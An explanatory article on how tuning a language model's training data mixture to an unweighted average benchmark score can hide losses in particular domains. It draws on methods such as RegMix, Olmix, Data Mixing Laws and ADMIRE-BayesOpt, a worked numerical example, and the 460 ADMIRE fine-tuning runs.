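# How tuning a language model's training data mixture to one average score can hide losses in particular domains

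## What is a data mixture, and how is one tuned to a single score?

A data mixture is the set of sources that make up a language model's training text, such as web pages, code, encyclopedias and mathematics, along with the share of training that each one receives. The shares matter because a training budget is finite, so every extra page of code replaces a page of something else. Developers used to set the shares by hand, but many now use a computer to search for the shares that give the best result on a single number, often the average score over many tests. That average can rise while the model gets worse at one subject, and a developer who looks only at the average will not notice.

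### Two lists of domains

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how, at each training step, the program picks sources at random in proportion to their shares of the mixture, draws passages from them and adjusts the model to make those passages more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller collection, typically instructions paired with good answers. Developers have to choose shares at both stages, according to *FastMix* (2026). In pretraining, they usually give one weight to a whole group of documents. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text is too vast for finer decisions.

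A source domain is a group of training data that has its own share of the mixture. Some developers divide the text by origin. The Pile, a widely used public collection, has 22 such domains, including GitHub, English Wikipedia and a set of general web pages called Pile-CC. Other developers divide the text by topic, or use a program to group similar pages into clusters.

With m source domains, the mixture is a vector of nonnegative shares p = (p₁, p₂, …, pₘ) that add up to 1. If the budget is 100 billion tokens and code has a share of 0.2, the model trains on 20 billion tokens of code. Developers often compare a tuned mixture with two simple ones: equal shares for every domain, and shares proportional to the amount of text in each domain. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that both are still regarded as strong baselines.

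An evaluation domain is a skill or subject that the developer wants to measure, such as coding or safety. The developer measures it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school mathematics problems, and MBPP of short programming tasks. One evaluation domain may have a single benchmark or dozens.

The categories of training data need not match the categories of benchmarks, even though "code" can appear in both. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of 17 instruction datasets and then estimated how much each dataset mattered to each benchmark. GSM8K depended on two synthetic mathematics datasets, as expected, but also on FLAN v2, a general collection with a lot of reasoning in it. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, depended partly on a dataset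 called No Robots. The dataset's name doesn't suggest why, but the researchers read its examples and found that many contain strict instructions.

The only link between a source domain and an evaluation domain is what training on one does to results on the other. Ye and colleagues put this link into a formula. The loss on evaluation domain i (a measure of how badly the model predicts text of that kind) is roughly

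Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + tᵢ₂p₂ + … + tᵢₘpₘ)

Here cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ, normally positive, sets the scale. More text from source j lowers the loss on i if tᵢⱼ is negative and raises it if tᵢⱼ is positive. When the researchers fitted the formula to five broad domains of the Pile, most pairs had little effect on each other. In some pairs, one domain helped the other, as when training on dialogue improved predictions of internet text. Other pairs conflicted. For example, training on symbolic data (code and mathematics) made the model worse at prose.

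### The score

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, give the cleanest statement of the problem. They developed their method while building Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Given n benchmarks, they look for the mixture p that minimises

(1/n) × [f₁(p) + f₂(p) + … + fₙ(p)]

where fᵢ(p) is the result on benchmark i of a model trained on mixture p. This is the unweighted average: every benchmark counts once.

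An unweighted average of task scores still gives more weight to subjects with more tasks. A subject with twenty tasks counts ten times as much as a subject with two. The *Olmix* experiments used 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and counted each programming language and each subtask of the academic exam MMLU as a separate task.

Olmix scores benchmarks in bits-per-byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, relative to the answer's length. Lower is better, so a developer minimises the average, whereas with the more familiar measure, accuracy (the percentage of items the model gets right), a developer wants the highest average. Bits-per-byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the number of bytes in that answer. If a model gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, that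 is ten bits, or 1.0 bits per byte. If better training doubles the probability to 1 in 512, the figure falls to 0.9.

In that example accuracy would probably not have moved, since the model will still hardly ever produce an answer with a probability of 1 in 512. Bits-per-byte is useful in practice because developers compare mixtures on small models, which fail hard tests almost completely whatever they were trained on. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two measures by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread of scores across different models divided by how much one model's score varies over its last few training checkpoints. Switching to bits-per-byte raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. They also checked whether small models (150 million parameters) trained on different datasets ranked in the same order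 as billion-parameter models trained on those same datasets. On MBPP, the order matched for 68% of pairs of datasets when models were scored by whether their programs worked, and for 95% when they were scored by bits-per-byte.

But users care about right answers, and a lower bits-per-byte does not guarantee more of them. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* is one attempt to connect the two, adding a second formula that estimates benchmark accuracy from loss.

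### Three steps, as RegMix took them

Evaluating the objective for even one mixture takes a great deal of compute, because it means training a model on that mixture. So most methods start with small proxy models. Developers train many of them, each on a different mixture, and record their scores. They fit a surrogate, a function that predicts the score from the shares alone. Then they search the surrogate for the mixture with the best predicted score and train the large model on that mixture. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) identifies this approach with a classical statistical design in which the ingredients of a blend must add up to a fixed total and the experimenter models how the result depends on their proportions.

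Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the recipe popular with *RegMix*. They drew 512 random mixtures of the 17 Pile domains that were still available without copyright problems. The mixtures were centred on the amount of text in each domain but varied enough to include very lopsided ones. On each mixture they trained a proxy model with a nominal one million parameters for a billion tokens. Training all 512 took about 2% of the computation needed to train a single billion-parameter model.

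As the surrogate, they used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict the score from the 17 shares. Once fitted, it could predict scores for a million mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time, so the third step could be a nearly brute-force search. To reduce the effect of an error in any one prediction, they averaged the 100 best mixtures and trained a billion-parameter model on the resulting mixture for 25 billion tokens.

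All of this assumes what Liu and colleagues call rank invariance: if mixture A beats mixture B in a tiny model, it also beats it in a large one. They tested this on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on mixtures that had not been used to fit the surrogate, and the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.97. Other evidence is less favorable. Ye and colleagues cite work in which the ranking of mixtures changes with model size and training length, so they extrapolate from proxies of several sizes. In their *Olmix* tests, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.73 between one-million-parameter proxies and billion-parameter models, against roughly 0.9 for proxies with 15 million or more parameters. They also concluded from RegMix's public code that its "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters, which would explain much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues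 still consider the evidence for transfer across scales limited.

RegMix chose its mixture to minimise the loss on Pile-CC, the web text, because that loss tracked benchmark results most closely. Liu and colleagues had considered minimising the loss over all domains but ran into practical difficulties. The resulting mixture gave 87% of the training to Pile-CC and 2% to Wikipedia, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026). The benchmark average was used only afterwards, to evaluate the mixture. RegMix's mixture averaged 47.3 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for the shares that the Pile's makers had chosen by hand.

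Later methods vary these steps. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains its proxies in three rounds of 64, 32 and 16, and uses each round's surrogate to choose which mixtures to try next. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the mixture change during training and beats RegMix with a quarter as many proxy models.

### Which methods aim at an average?

*Olmix* includes a table comparing its new method with six earlier ones. The details below on proxies and surrogates come from that table. The last column, which is not in the *Olmix* table, gives the quantity that each search optimises.

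| Method | Proxy size (parameters) | Proxy runs | Surrogate | What the search optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix (Liu and colleagues) | 1 million (nominal) | 512 for 17 domains | LightGBM | Loss on one domain, Pile-CC |
| Data Mixing Laws (Ye and colleagues) | 70 to 410 million | 20 for 7 domains | Exponential formula | Loss over all domains, weighted by their share of the validation text |
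| CLIMB (Diao and colleagues) | 350 million | 112 for 21 domains | LightGBM | Validation results on three benchmarks |
| ADMIRE-BayesOpt (Chen and colleagues) | 1 and 60 million | 101 for 17 domains | Gaussian process | Unweighted average over all validation datasets |
| Olmix (Chen and colleagues) | 30 million | 3 × (domains + 1) | Exponential formula | Unweighted average bits-per-byte over all tasks |

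The two methods missing here, AutoScale and *BiMix* (2024), fit a separate power law for each domain or task. *Olmix* also has a row for that distinction, "aggregated" versus "per-task", which records only whether the surrogate predicts the average directly or predicts each task first. A per-task method can still tune the mixture to a single score. Olmix, for example, fits one surrogate per task and then minimises their plain mean.

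The number of proxy runs varies widely, partly because of the choice of surrogate. Chen and colleagues found that the number of runs needed for the exponential formula grows in proportion to the number of domains, so 17 domains would need 54 runs, compared with the 512 that RegMix used. LightGBM needed more data, and with 24 domains it still predicted poorly after 118 runs.

Two of the five methods in the table aim at an unweighted average. Data Mixing Laws aims at a weighted one, and because its validation set is mostly web text, the score mostly reflects performance on web text. The plain average is more common than this small sample suggests. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) calls equal weights over the domains the typical choice of target. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that a range of existing methods all amount to minimising average loss, and differ in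 what they assume about how loss responds to each domain's share of the mixture. RegMix and CLIMB aim their searches at other targets, but the researchers still use a benchmark average to show that their mixtures beat the alternatives.

### Why developers want one number

Developers tune a mixture to a single score mostly because there may be no mixture that is best on every benchmark. The RegMix paper compares six ways to choose the data. RegMix's mixture scored highest on seven of the 14 benchmarks, training on Pile-CC alone on five, and the hand-made shares on two. Someone who has to train one model must still pick, and can do so by the average score, which was 47.3 for RegMix's mixture, 46.8 for Pile-CC alone and 45.1 for the hand-made shares.

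A search program needs a single number even more than a person does. ADMIRE-BayesOpt chooses each new proxy run by how much its mixture is likely to improve on the best score so far, and there is no clear "best" when some scores rise and others fall. ADMIRE-BayesOpt also published the results of 460 fine-tuning runs, so that others can search them without training anything. In Olmix, averaging also makes the search easier. The average its surrogate predicts is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the shares, so a standard solver can find the minimum directly.

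Developers also like averages because random errors in separate tests partly cancel. A single benchmark can still have a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the average, because the average includes noisy tests as well as steady ones. In the measurements of Heineman and colleagues, the average of 30 tasks had a ratio of 10.0, compared with 1.2 for GSM8K, 23.8 for the reading test SQuAD and 27.9 for the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Scoring in bits-per-byte raised the ratio to 31.5 for the average and 61.8 for TriviaQA. Averaging also hides real changes when a mixture raises some scores and lowers others, because the gains and losses partly cancel and narrow the differences a developer is trying to measure.

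A better argument for the average is that it covers more skills, since a steady score on a trivia test doesn't show whether a model has become worse at code. There is some evidence that tuning on a few benchmarks can be enough, but it comes from similar tasks. Diao and colleagues tuned CLIMB on three benchmarks, and their billion-parameter model also improved on three others not used in the search. Compared with a random mixture, it gained 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge, 2.6 on WinoGrande and 0.9 on Social IQA. All six benchmarks test everyday reasoning or school science, and none tests programming or mathematics.

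## How can the average rise while a domain gets worse?

Including a skill in the average does little to protect it. With n benchmarks, a drop of n points on one lowers the average by only one point, and gains totaling n points on the others cancel it. *Olmix*, by Chen and colleagues, uses 52 benchmarks. With that many, a 10-point drop on one does not lower the average if each of the other 51 improves by 0.2 points.

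Tuning the mixture can make a domain worse because the training budget is fixed, so raising one source domain's share means lowering another's. Suppose that each source domain helps only the matching evaluation domain, and that more data always helps. Then any mixture that differs from the reference mixture gives at least one source domain a smaller share, and the matching evaluation domain gets worse. Under these assumptions, the tuning objective determines only which domains get worse and by how much.

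### A worked example

Take an invented model tested on three subjects, with one benchmark each. Mathematics data has share a, coding data has share b and general reading has share c, where a + b + c = 1. The scores are

mathematics = 20 + 60√a

coding = 50 + 30√b

reading = 80 + 10√c

This model does fairly well at reading whatever it trains on, but it does poorly at mathematics without mathematics data. The benefit to a subject grows with the square root of its data, so doubling the benefit takes four times the data.

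At equal shares, one more percentage point of the training budget would add about 0.52 points to mathematics, 0.26 to coding and only 0.09 to reading. So moving data from reading to mathematics raises the average. As the mathematics share grows, each further addition helps less, and each further cut to reading hurts more. The average peaks where the marginal gains (the slopes of the three score curves) are equal:

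30/√a = 15/√b = 5/√c

Solving this together with a + b + c = 1 gives shares in the ratio 36 : 9 : 1.

| Subject | Equal share | Score | Best-average share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.333 | 54.6 | 0.783 | 73.1 |
| Coding | 0.333 | 67.3 | 0.196 | 63.3 |
| Reading | 0.333 | 85.8 | 0.022 | 81.5 |
| Average | | 69.2 | | 72.6 |

The average rises 3.4 points even though coding and reading each fall by about 4, because mathematics gains about 18.

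With more benchmarks, and with sources that affect several of them, the condition for the best average becomes

∂f₁/∂pⱼ + ∂f₂/∂pⱼ + … + ∂fₙ/∂pⱼ = λ

for every source domain j that has a share above zero. Here fᵢ is the score on benchmark i, higher being better, and λ is the same number for every such source. (A source with no share at all can have a smaller sum.) The condition compares slopes at one mixture. A per-domain drop is a difference between two mixtures, so the condition says nothing about whether any single domain went up or down on the way. It is compatible with every domain improving, and also with one large gain and many losses.

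It also means the average is nearly flat around its peak. If the developer in the example moved one percentage point of the budget back from mathematics to reading, reading would recover 0.3 points and the average would fall by about 0.01. The change would still be a loss under an objective that contains only the average.

The more slowly returns diminish, the more lopsided the best mixture becomes. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) derives a formula for this, assuming that the benefit of a source domain with share p grows like p to the power 1 − r, with r between 0 and 1. The best share is then proportional to the domain's coefficient to the power 1/r, up to any cap on that domain. The example uses r = 1/2, so mathematics, with twice coding's coefficient, gets four times the data. At r = 1 the benefit is logarithmic, and the same coefficients would give less lopsided shares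 of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, though coding and reading would still have less than a third each. As r approaches 0 the benefit becomes a straight line, and the best mixture fills the most useful domain to its cap, then the next, until the budget runs out. When Baniecki and colleagues tuned a mixture of 24 web topics for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, four topics reached their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. Switching to the logarithmic form brought in four more topics.

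### The weights inside an unweighted average

A subject with more benchmarks counts for more in an unweighted average, and that alone can determine which domain loses. If the developer in the example tests coding in four programming languages and enters each as a separate benchmark, four of the six benchmarks in the average are now coding. If all four respond to data in the same way, the shares that give the highest average become 0.199 for mathematics, 0.796 for coding and 0.006 for reading.

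Compared with equal shares, the tuned mixture raises the coding score from 67.3 to 76.8 and lowers the mathematics score from 54.6 to 46.8. The six-benchmark average rises by 4.1 points, but the average over the three subjects, each counted once, falls from 69.2 to 68.1. The six-benchmark average gives coding four times the weight of mathematics because of how someone split up the tests, not because anyone chose that weighting.

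Chen and colleagues used these weights explicitly in *Olmix* when they tried fitting one surrogate for each family of tasks (mathematics, code and question answering). To reproduce the plain average, they had to multiply each family's predicted result by its number of tasks divided by n.

Benchmarks whose scores change a lot with the data mixture also have more influence on the average, even when every domain has just one benchmark. A benchmark that hardly changes between mixtures can't affect their ranking much. Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web text. Across 24 of these, loss on code was on average 0.89 from the middle of its range, compared with 0.13 for books and 0.08 for web text. Some of those mixtures contained no code, which widens the range for code, but code would still decide most comparisons in a plain average of the three losses.

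The unit of measurement also matters. *Chameleon* (2025), which presents a method for choosing mixtures, compares its own mixture with the one from Data Mixing Laws in models with 684 million parameters. It reports the results in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between). The Data Mixing Laws mixture did better on arXiv papers (7.55 against 8.31) and on GitHub, while Chameleon's did better on books (39.23 against 45.06) and on web text. The comparison is a little unfair to Data Mixing Laws, since Ye and colleagues had tuned that mixture for a different collection of data.

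For the same two models, averaging perplexities would make the gap on books count almost eight times as much as the gap on arXiv. Averaging losses, which are the logarithms of perplexities, would make the books gap count only 1.4 times as much.

### How one source affects several domains

The example assumes that mathematics data has no effect on coding, but Data Mixing Laws drops that assumption. In its exponential formula, given in the previous section, the cross-domain terms are the coefficients tᵢⱼ that link source j to a different evaluation domain i. Ye and colleagues first trained models on five mixtures of GitHub and web text. They found that after subtracting a constant from each domain's loss, the logarithm of the result was linear in that domain's share of the mixture. They then added books and compared four ways of extending the formula to three sources. Two predicted well, and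 they kept the one with fewer coefficients. On eight mixtures not used for fitting, its average error was below 0.01 for books and web text and about 0.04 for code.

Suppose a developer moves a small share δ from source l to source j. The loss on domain i changes by approximately

δ · (tᵢⱼ − tᵢₗ) · (Lᵢ − cᵢ)

Domain i improves if source j has a lower coefficient than the source it displaces. Only the difference between the coefficients matters because the shares add up to 1, so adding the same number to all of domain i's coefficients has the same effect as changing the scale factor kᵢ. A source with a negative coefficient, which looks helpful on its own, can still make a domain worse if it displaces a more helpful source.

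The last factor, Lᵢ − cᵢ, is the part of the loss that a better mixture could still remove. It acts as another hidden weight, so domains with a lot of removable loss affect the search more than domains already close to their limit.

If the developer cared about only one domain, the best mixture under this formula would come entirely from the source with the lowest coefficient. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) uses a different formula and reaches a similar result. For a single task, the best mixture gives the largest permitted shares to the domains with the largest coefficients and leaves the rest at the minimum. Under either formula, a balanced mixture is a compromise between domains that would each do best with a lopsided one.

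*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models for which Chen and colleagues built Olmix, describes real conflicts of this kind. The developers ran trials for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Giving more weight to mathematics and code improved both but made question answering significantly worse. Giving more weight to question answering hardly improved it, and hurt mathematics and code. Question answering here resembles reading in the invented example. Extra data of its own kind improves it little, so a search for the highest average would tend to give that data little weight. Conflicts also appeared within single datasets. A set of flashcards made from Reddit posts improved results on multiple-choice questions and some coding tasks, but lowered them in mathematics and on questions that require a written answer.

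Conflict between domains can be just as sharp when developers continue training a finished model. Ye and colleagues further trained a small model, originally trained on the Pile, on mixtures of the Pile and Python code. Too much Python made it worse at the original text. They fitted the formula to four such mixtures and used it to find the share of Python that would leave loss on the Pile unchanged. A model trained at that share kept roughly its old loss on the Pile and improved at Python. Developers can therefore use the same fitted curves to predict a drop, provided they check each domain separately.

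If the coefficients are wrong enough, a developer can lose performance in a domain without improving the average. In *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues compared methods that each rely on a table of cross-domain effects much like Ye and colleagues' coefficients. One of them, DoReMi, adjusts shares during a trial run and in effect sets every cross-domain entry to zero. When Chen and colleagues checked the tables against effects fitted to real training runs, the entries were often far off, and the methods with the worst entries tended to perform worst. No existing method consistently beat equal shares on average perplexity, and the worst result was 6.9 points behind.

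### When nothing has to get worse

Changing the mixture helps every domain if the source that gains share is at least as useful to each domain as the source that loses it. Replacing spam with clean general text would probably meet this condition. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives a milder example. It compares a model trained on a mixture tuned for the average loss over all its domains with one trained on equal shares. The tuned model scored at least as high on every benchmark listed, with 60 against 46 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 72 against 70 on HellaSwag. But it scored lower than another listed model, trained on a base mixture, on ARC-Challenge (40 against 43) and Social IQA (52 against 53), so whether the tuned mixture shows losses depends on which model it is compared with.

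Transfer between subjects can also prevent a loss. In the invented example, if a page of mathematics does 31% as much for coding as a page of coding data, the coding score becomes 50 + 30√(b + 0.31a). At the tuned shares in the table, the coding score then no longer falls, because the extra mathematics makes up for the missing code.

Those shares no longer give the best average. A new search would drop coding data altogether and give 98% of the budget to mathematics. The average would rise from 70.1 at equal shares to 75.8, but coding would fall from 69.8 to 66.6. Transfer makes a domain's own data easier to replace, and a search for the best average will replace it if the other subjects gain enough. So even when two data sources help each other's domains, tuning to the average can make one of those domains worse.

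Transfer is also harder to detect than it may seem. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* reanalyses the 512 RegMix proxy runs using a formula with a separate term for each pair of sources. Of the 63 pairs it kept, 51 gave a lower loss together than the two sources' separate effects would predict, and 12 gave a higher one. The four strongest helpful pairs all combined web text with arXiv papers, biomedical articles, court documents or code. The researchers interpret this as the sources complementing each other, but diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. If the first half of the web text provides most of the reduction in loss, then replacing the second half with arXiv papers raises the loss only slightly, even if the papers teach the model nothing useful. The analysis also concerns only one validation loss, so a helpful pair could still harm a domain that this loss doesn't measure.

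A larger model might seem to be another way out, since it has room to learn more. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* gives a theory of when this works. It assumes that all domains share basic skills such as grammar and simple logic, while their rarer, specialised skills differ. A model of limited size can't learn everything, so it learns the skills that reduce its training loss most. More code in the mixture makes rare coding skills more valuable, and they crowd out rare skills from other domains. The loss on domain i is then approximately

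Lᵢ = cᵢ · xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ · (D · pᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

where xᵢ measures how far down domain i's list of skills the model gets, D is the total number of training tokens, and Eᵢ is loss that nothing can remove. (The other letters are constants for each domain, separate from those in the earlier formula.) The first term reflects the limit on the model's size. It depends on every share in the mixture, because the domains compete for the same room. The second depends only on how much of domain i's own data the model has seen.

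According to the theory, if model size were the only limit, the best training shares would equal the domains' weights in the objective. For an unweighted average, those weights are equal, so tuning would not change a mixture that started with equal shares. The theory's second term moves the best mixture away from equal shares, towards domains that are harder to learn. A very large model makes the first term negligible but leaves the second in place. More training data shrinks the second term, so the same cut in a domain's share does less damage. But as long as the data budget is finite, giving one domain a larger share still leaves less for the others.

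There is some evidence for the theory. When it was fitted to 64 of RegMix's billion-parameter models, it predicted domain losses with an average error of 1.5%, compared with 7.0% for the exponential formula. Its assumption that specialised skills don't overlap is obviously too strict, but its error stayed low in tests on artificial data where up to 40% of the skills overlapped.

Model size may also change which domain gets worse. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* reports on small, medium and large models trained on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. For knowledge, going from small to large reduced the loss 4.3 times as much as going from small to medium. For mathematics, the ratio was 2.4. The paper interprets this as a sign that training divides a model's capacity differently as the model grows. If so, a decline in a domain's performance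 in a small proxy model may be larger or smaller in the larger model it stands for.

### Scarce data and imperfect predictions

The invented example assumes an endless supply of every kind of text. In practice, a developer who wants more mathematics than exists has to repeat it. Chen and colleagues give the case of a mixture with 40% code when code makes up only 5% of the available text: if the training run is as long as the whole collection, the model sees each piece of code eight times. Earlier work that they cite found little harm from up to four passes over the same data, with worse results beyond that. In *Olmix*, they therefore cap each source's share at

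pⱼ ≤ k · Nⱼ / R

where Nⱼ is the number of tokens available in source j, R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the largest number of passes allowed.

A cap like this can protect a domain by accident. Suppose there is only enough mathematics for half of the budget in the example. The best shares become 0.5 for mathematics, 0.45 for coding and 0.05 for reading. Mathematics then scores 62.4, and coding rises to 70.1, almost 3 points above its score at equal shares instead of 4 below. Reading still drops, to 82.2. Chen and colleagues saw the same kind of shift when they varied the cap on real web topics. As they allowed more repetition, the share of software development rose steadily and the share of literature fell. They concluded that literature had received a larger share mostly because more useful text was scarce. A developer who finds more code to train on could therefore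 lower a model's results on literature without changing the objective.

The example also assumes that the developer knows the three score curves exactly. A real search has only a surrogate for them, and the mixture it predicts to be best may not be. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the exact solution with one that penalized moving away from shares proportional to the size of each source. The exact solution necessarily had the best predicted average, but when they trained billion-parameter models, the mixture with the penalty did better. Some of the difference between a tuned mixture and its starting point may therefore come from errors in the surrogate, and a domain can lose data because of those errors too.

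## What did 460 fine-tuning runs on different mixtures show?

Checking whether a tuned average hides losses in practice requires many models that differ only in their data mixture. The 460 runs that Chen and colleagues published with ADMIRE-BayesOpt, as a dataset called ADMIRE IFT Runs (IFT stands for instruction fine-tuning), make this possible. Among the largest models, the mixture with the best average score had the lowest score on a programming test. The paper came out in August 2025 and later that year in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which lists Chen and colleagues in a different order, with Xu Ouyang first.

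### The mixtures and the models

The training data came from Tülu 3, an open project for fine-tuning language models. Its collection has 939,344 examples in 17 datasets, which cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction following, general knowledge and safety. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the project's developers set the datasets' shares by hand. They first looked for the best mixture for each skill, ignoring the others, to estimate the highest score they could reach on each test. Then they combined these mixtures and kept adding and removing datasets to improve the skills that lagged behind, a step that a search for the highest average doesn't include.

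Chen and colleagues drew 256 random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating lists of shares that add up to 1. They based the distribution on the hand-made shares, so the mixtures scatter around those shares, but some are close to equal and others concentrate on a few datasets. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, reused the runs and printed the exact shares of a few mixtures. The table groups the datasets by subject for two of these mixtures and for the one that they rank first for models with 3 billion parameters. (Their lists have 19 entries instead of 17, probably because the released files split some datasets.)

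| Type of data | Example 1 | Example 2 | Ranked first at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.4% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Coding | 14.3% | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| Many languages (the Aya dataset) | 20.9% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Safety and refusals | 9.0% | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| Following exact instructions | 1.1% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Everything else | 17.3% | 16.5% | 24.2% |

Every run used 200,000 training examples, so the first example mixture included about 28,500 coding examples and the second about 13,900. The top-ranked mixture contains a fair amount of everything, unlike the lopsided mixtures in the previous section.

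Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained the half-billion-parameter model on all 256 mixtures, the 3-billion model on 128 of them, and the 7-billion model on 76 of those 128. Every run used the Tülu 3 project's training settings. The 460 runs took 13,119 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

They tested each model on 17 benchmarks. Twelve are development benchmarks, which developers normally use to choose a mixture. The other five are unseen benchmarks, which developers usually leave out of that choice and may not run at all. The distinction matters because developers often create training data with a particular development benchmark in mind. One Tülu 3 dataset, for instance, is meant to improve results on IFEval, which tests exact instruction following.

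### How the search picks a mixture

ADMIRE-BayesOpt fits a Gaussian process to the unweighted averages of the finished runs. This is a statistical model that gives a predicted score for any untried mixture, along with a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar mixtures get similar scores. For two mixtures p and q, the assumed correlation between their scores is

exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ²)

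where ‖p − q‖ is the distance between the two lists of shares. The program estimates σ from the data. A large σ means that even quite different mixtures should score alike.

To choose the next run, the program calculates the expected improvement of each candidate mixture:

E[max(0, y − y*)]

Here y is the candidate's uncertain score and y* is the best score so far. Suppose the best average so far is 59.0. One candidate has a predicted average of 59.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 58.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Their expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.31 points, respectively. The program tries the second because it has a better chance of a large gain, although it will probably score below the current best. When the budget runs out, the program recommends the mixture with the highest predicted average.

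A more elaborate version also chooses which size of model to train next. It assumes that results at different sizes are related, and it weighs how much each run is likely to reveal about the best possible score against the compute the run needs. It trains almost only the smallest models at first and moves to larger ones later.

In the experiments, both versions chose from runs that Chen and colleagues had already finished, including 60 of the 76 at 7 billion parameters. The elaborate version found the best mixture after the equivalent of 5,652 minutes of training, 2.2 times as fast as the simpler version and 4.4 times as fast as the competing methods. ADMIRE-BayesOpt and RegMix both found mixtures with a higher average score than the hand-made Tülu 3 mixture, while DoReMi's mixture had a lower one.

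A faster search doesn't protect a weak domain, though. Olmix's separate surrogates let a developer check for predicted drops in individual domains before training the large model. The Gaussian process doesn't allow this check because it works only with averages.

The differences in average score that guide the search are also very small. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.19 when trained on the mixture recommended by a search that used only half-billion-parameter proxies, and 59.35 when the search used the 7-billion runs themselves. That gain of 0.16 points is smaller than the effect of a 5-point drop on one of 17 benchmarks, which lowers a plain average by 0.29 points.

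### The best and worst mixtures, benchmark by benchmark

The 7-billion-parameter models have average scores from roughly 57 to 60 out of 100. The best and worst mixtures are only about 3 points apart, so someone looking only at the averages might conclude that the choice of mixture hardly matters.

Chen and colleagues report that the mixture with the best overall score ranks near the top on some benchmarks, in the middle on others, and at the very bottom on HumanEval, where models write short Python functions. In several cases, the mixture with the worst overall score beat it. They call the margin in these cases significant but don't support this with a statistical test. With only one model per mixture at each size, the runs don't directly show how much of any gap is due to chance.

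The paper plots the per-benchmark scores but doesn't include a table of exact values. It singles out four benchmarks to compare the best and worst overall mixtures at 7 billion parameters. The ranges below are approximate and come from the axes of those plots. The last column gives the most that each benchmark could change a plain average of 17 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Range of scores | Largest effect on the average |
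|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 89 to 94 | 0.29 |
| PopQA | Facts, including obscure ones | 19.0 to 20.0 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 61.5 to 62.5 | 0.06 |
| Natural Questions | Questions people typed into a search engine | 26.0 to 27.5 | 0.09 |

HumanEval is the clearest case of a hidden loss. Its scores span about 5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst averages, but a drop from the top of that range to the bottom lowers the average by only 0.29 points.

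Scores on the other three benchmarks in the table vary so little that a reversal there matters less. On PopQA, for example, the worst-overall mixture could beat the best-overall one by only about 1 point. The best-overall mixture's lead must therefore come mostly from benchmarks outside the table. If the overall score is a plain mean of 17 benchmarks, a 3-point lead is about 51 points in total. HumanEval adds nothing to that lead, because the best-overall mixture is at the bottom there, and the three question-answering tests can add at most 3.5 points. The other 13 benchmarks must account for at least 47 points, or more than 3.5 each on average.

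No developer would deploy the mixture with the worst overall score, so the tuned mixture's loss to it on some benchmark isn't the loss a developer would face in practice. Measuring that loss would require comparing the tuned mixture with the hand-made shares on every benchmark, but the paper compares them only by their averages. Still, the 76 mixtures scatter around the hand-made shares, so a typical one is a reasonable reference. By that standard, the HumanEval result is a per-domain drop, since a mixture at the very bottom on HumanEval did worse than a typical one.

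Another useful comparison is between the best-overall mixture, p*, and the best that any tested mixture achieved on the same benchmark. For benchmark i, the shortfall is

sᵢ = max fᵢ(p) − fᵢ(p*)

where the maximum is over all the tested mixtures p. For HumanEval it is close to the full 5 points. This resembles what the Tülu 3 developers did when they built a separate mixture for each skill to see how high its score could go. It shows how much a developer gives up in each domain by choosing one mixture for everything, although the maximum also picks up lucky runs and so makes the shortfall look larger than it is.

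### Choosing on some of the benchmarks

Developers often choose a mixture by its development benchmarks alone, because running more tests takes time and money. Chen and colleagues checked how this would have worked for the 7-billion-parameter models. The mixture with the best development average did noticeably worse than the best overall mixture once they counted the unseen benchmarks too. Choosing by the unseen benchmarks alone, as a developer might do to concentrate on harder tests, also gave a poor overall result. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should choose by all the benchmarks together.

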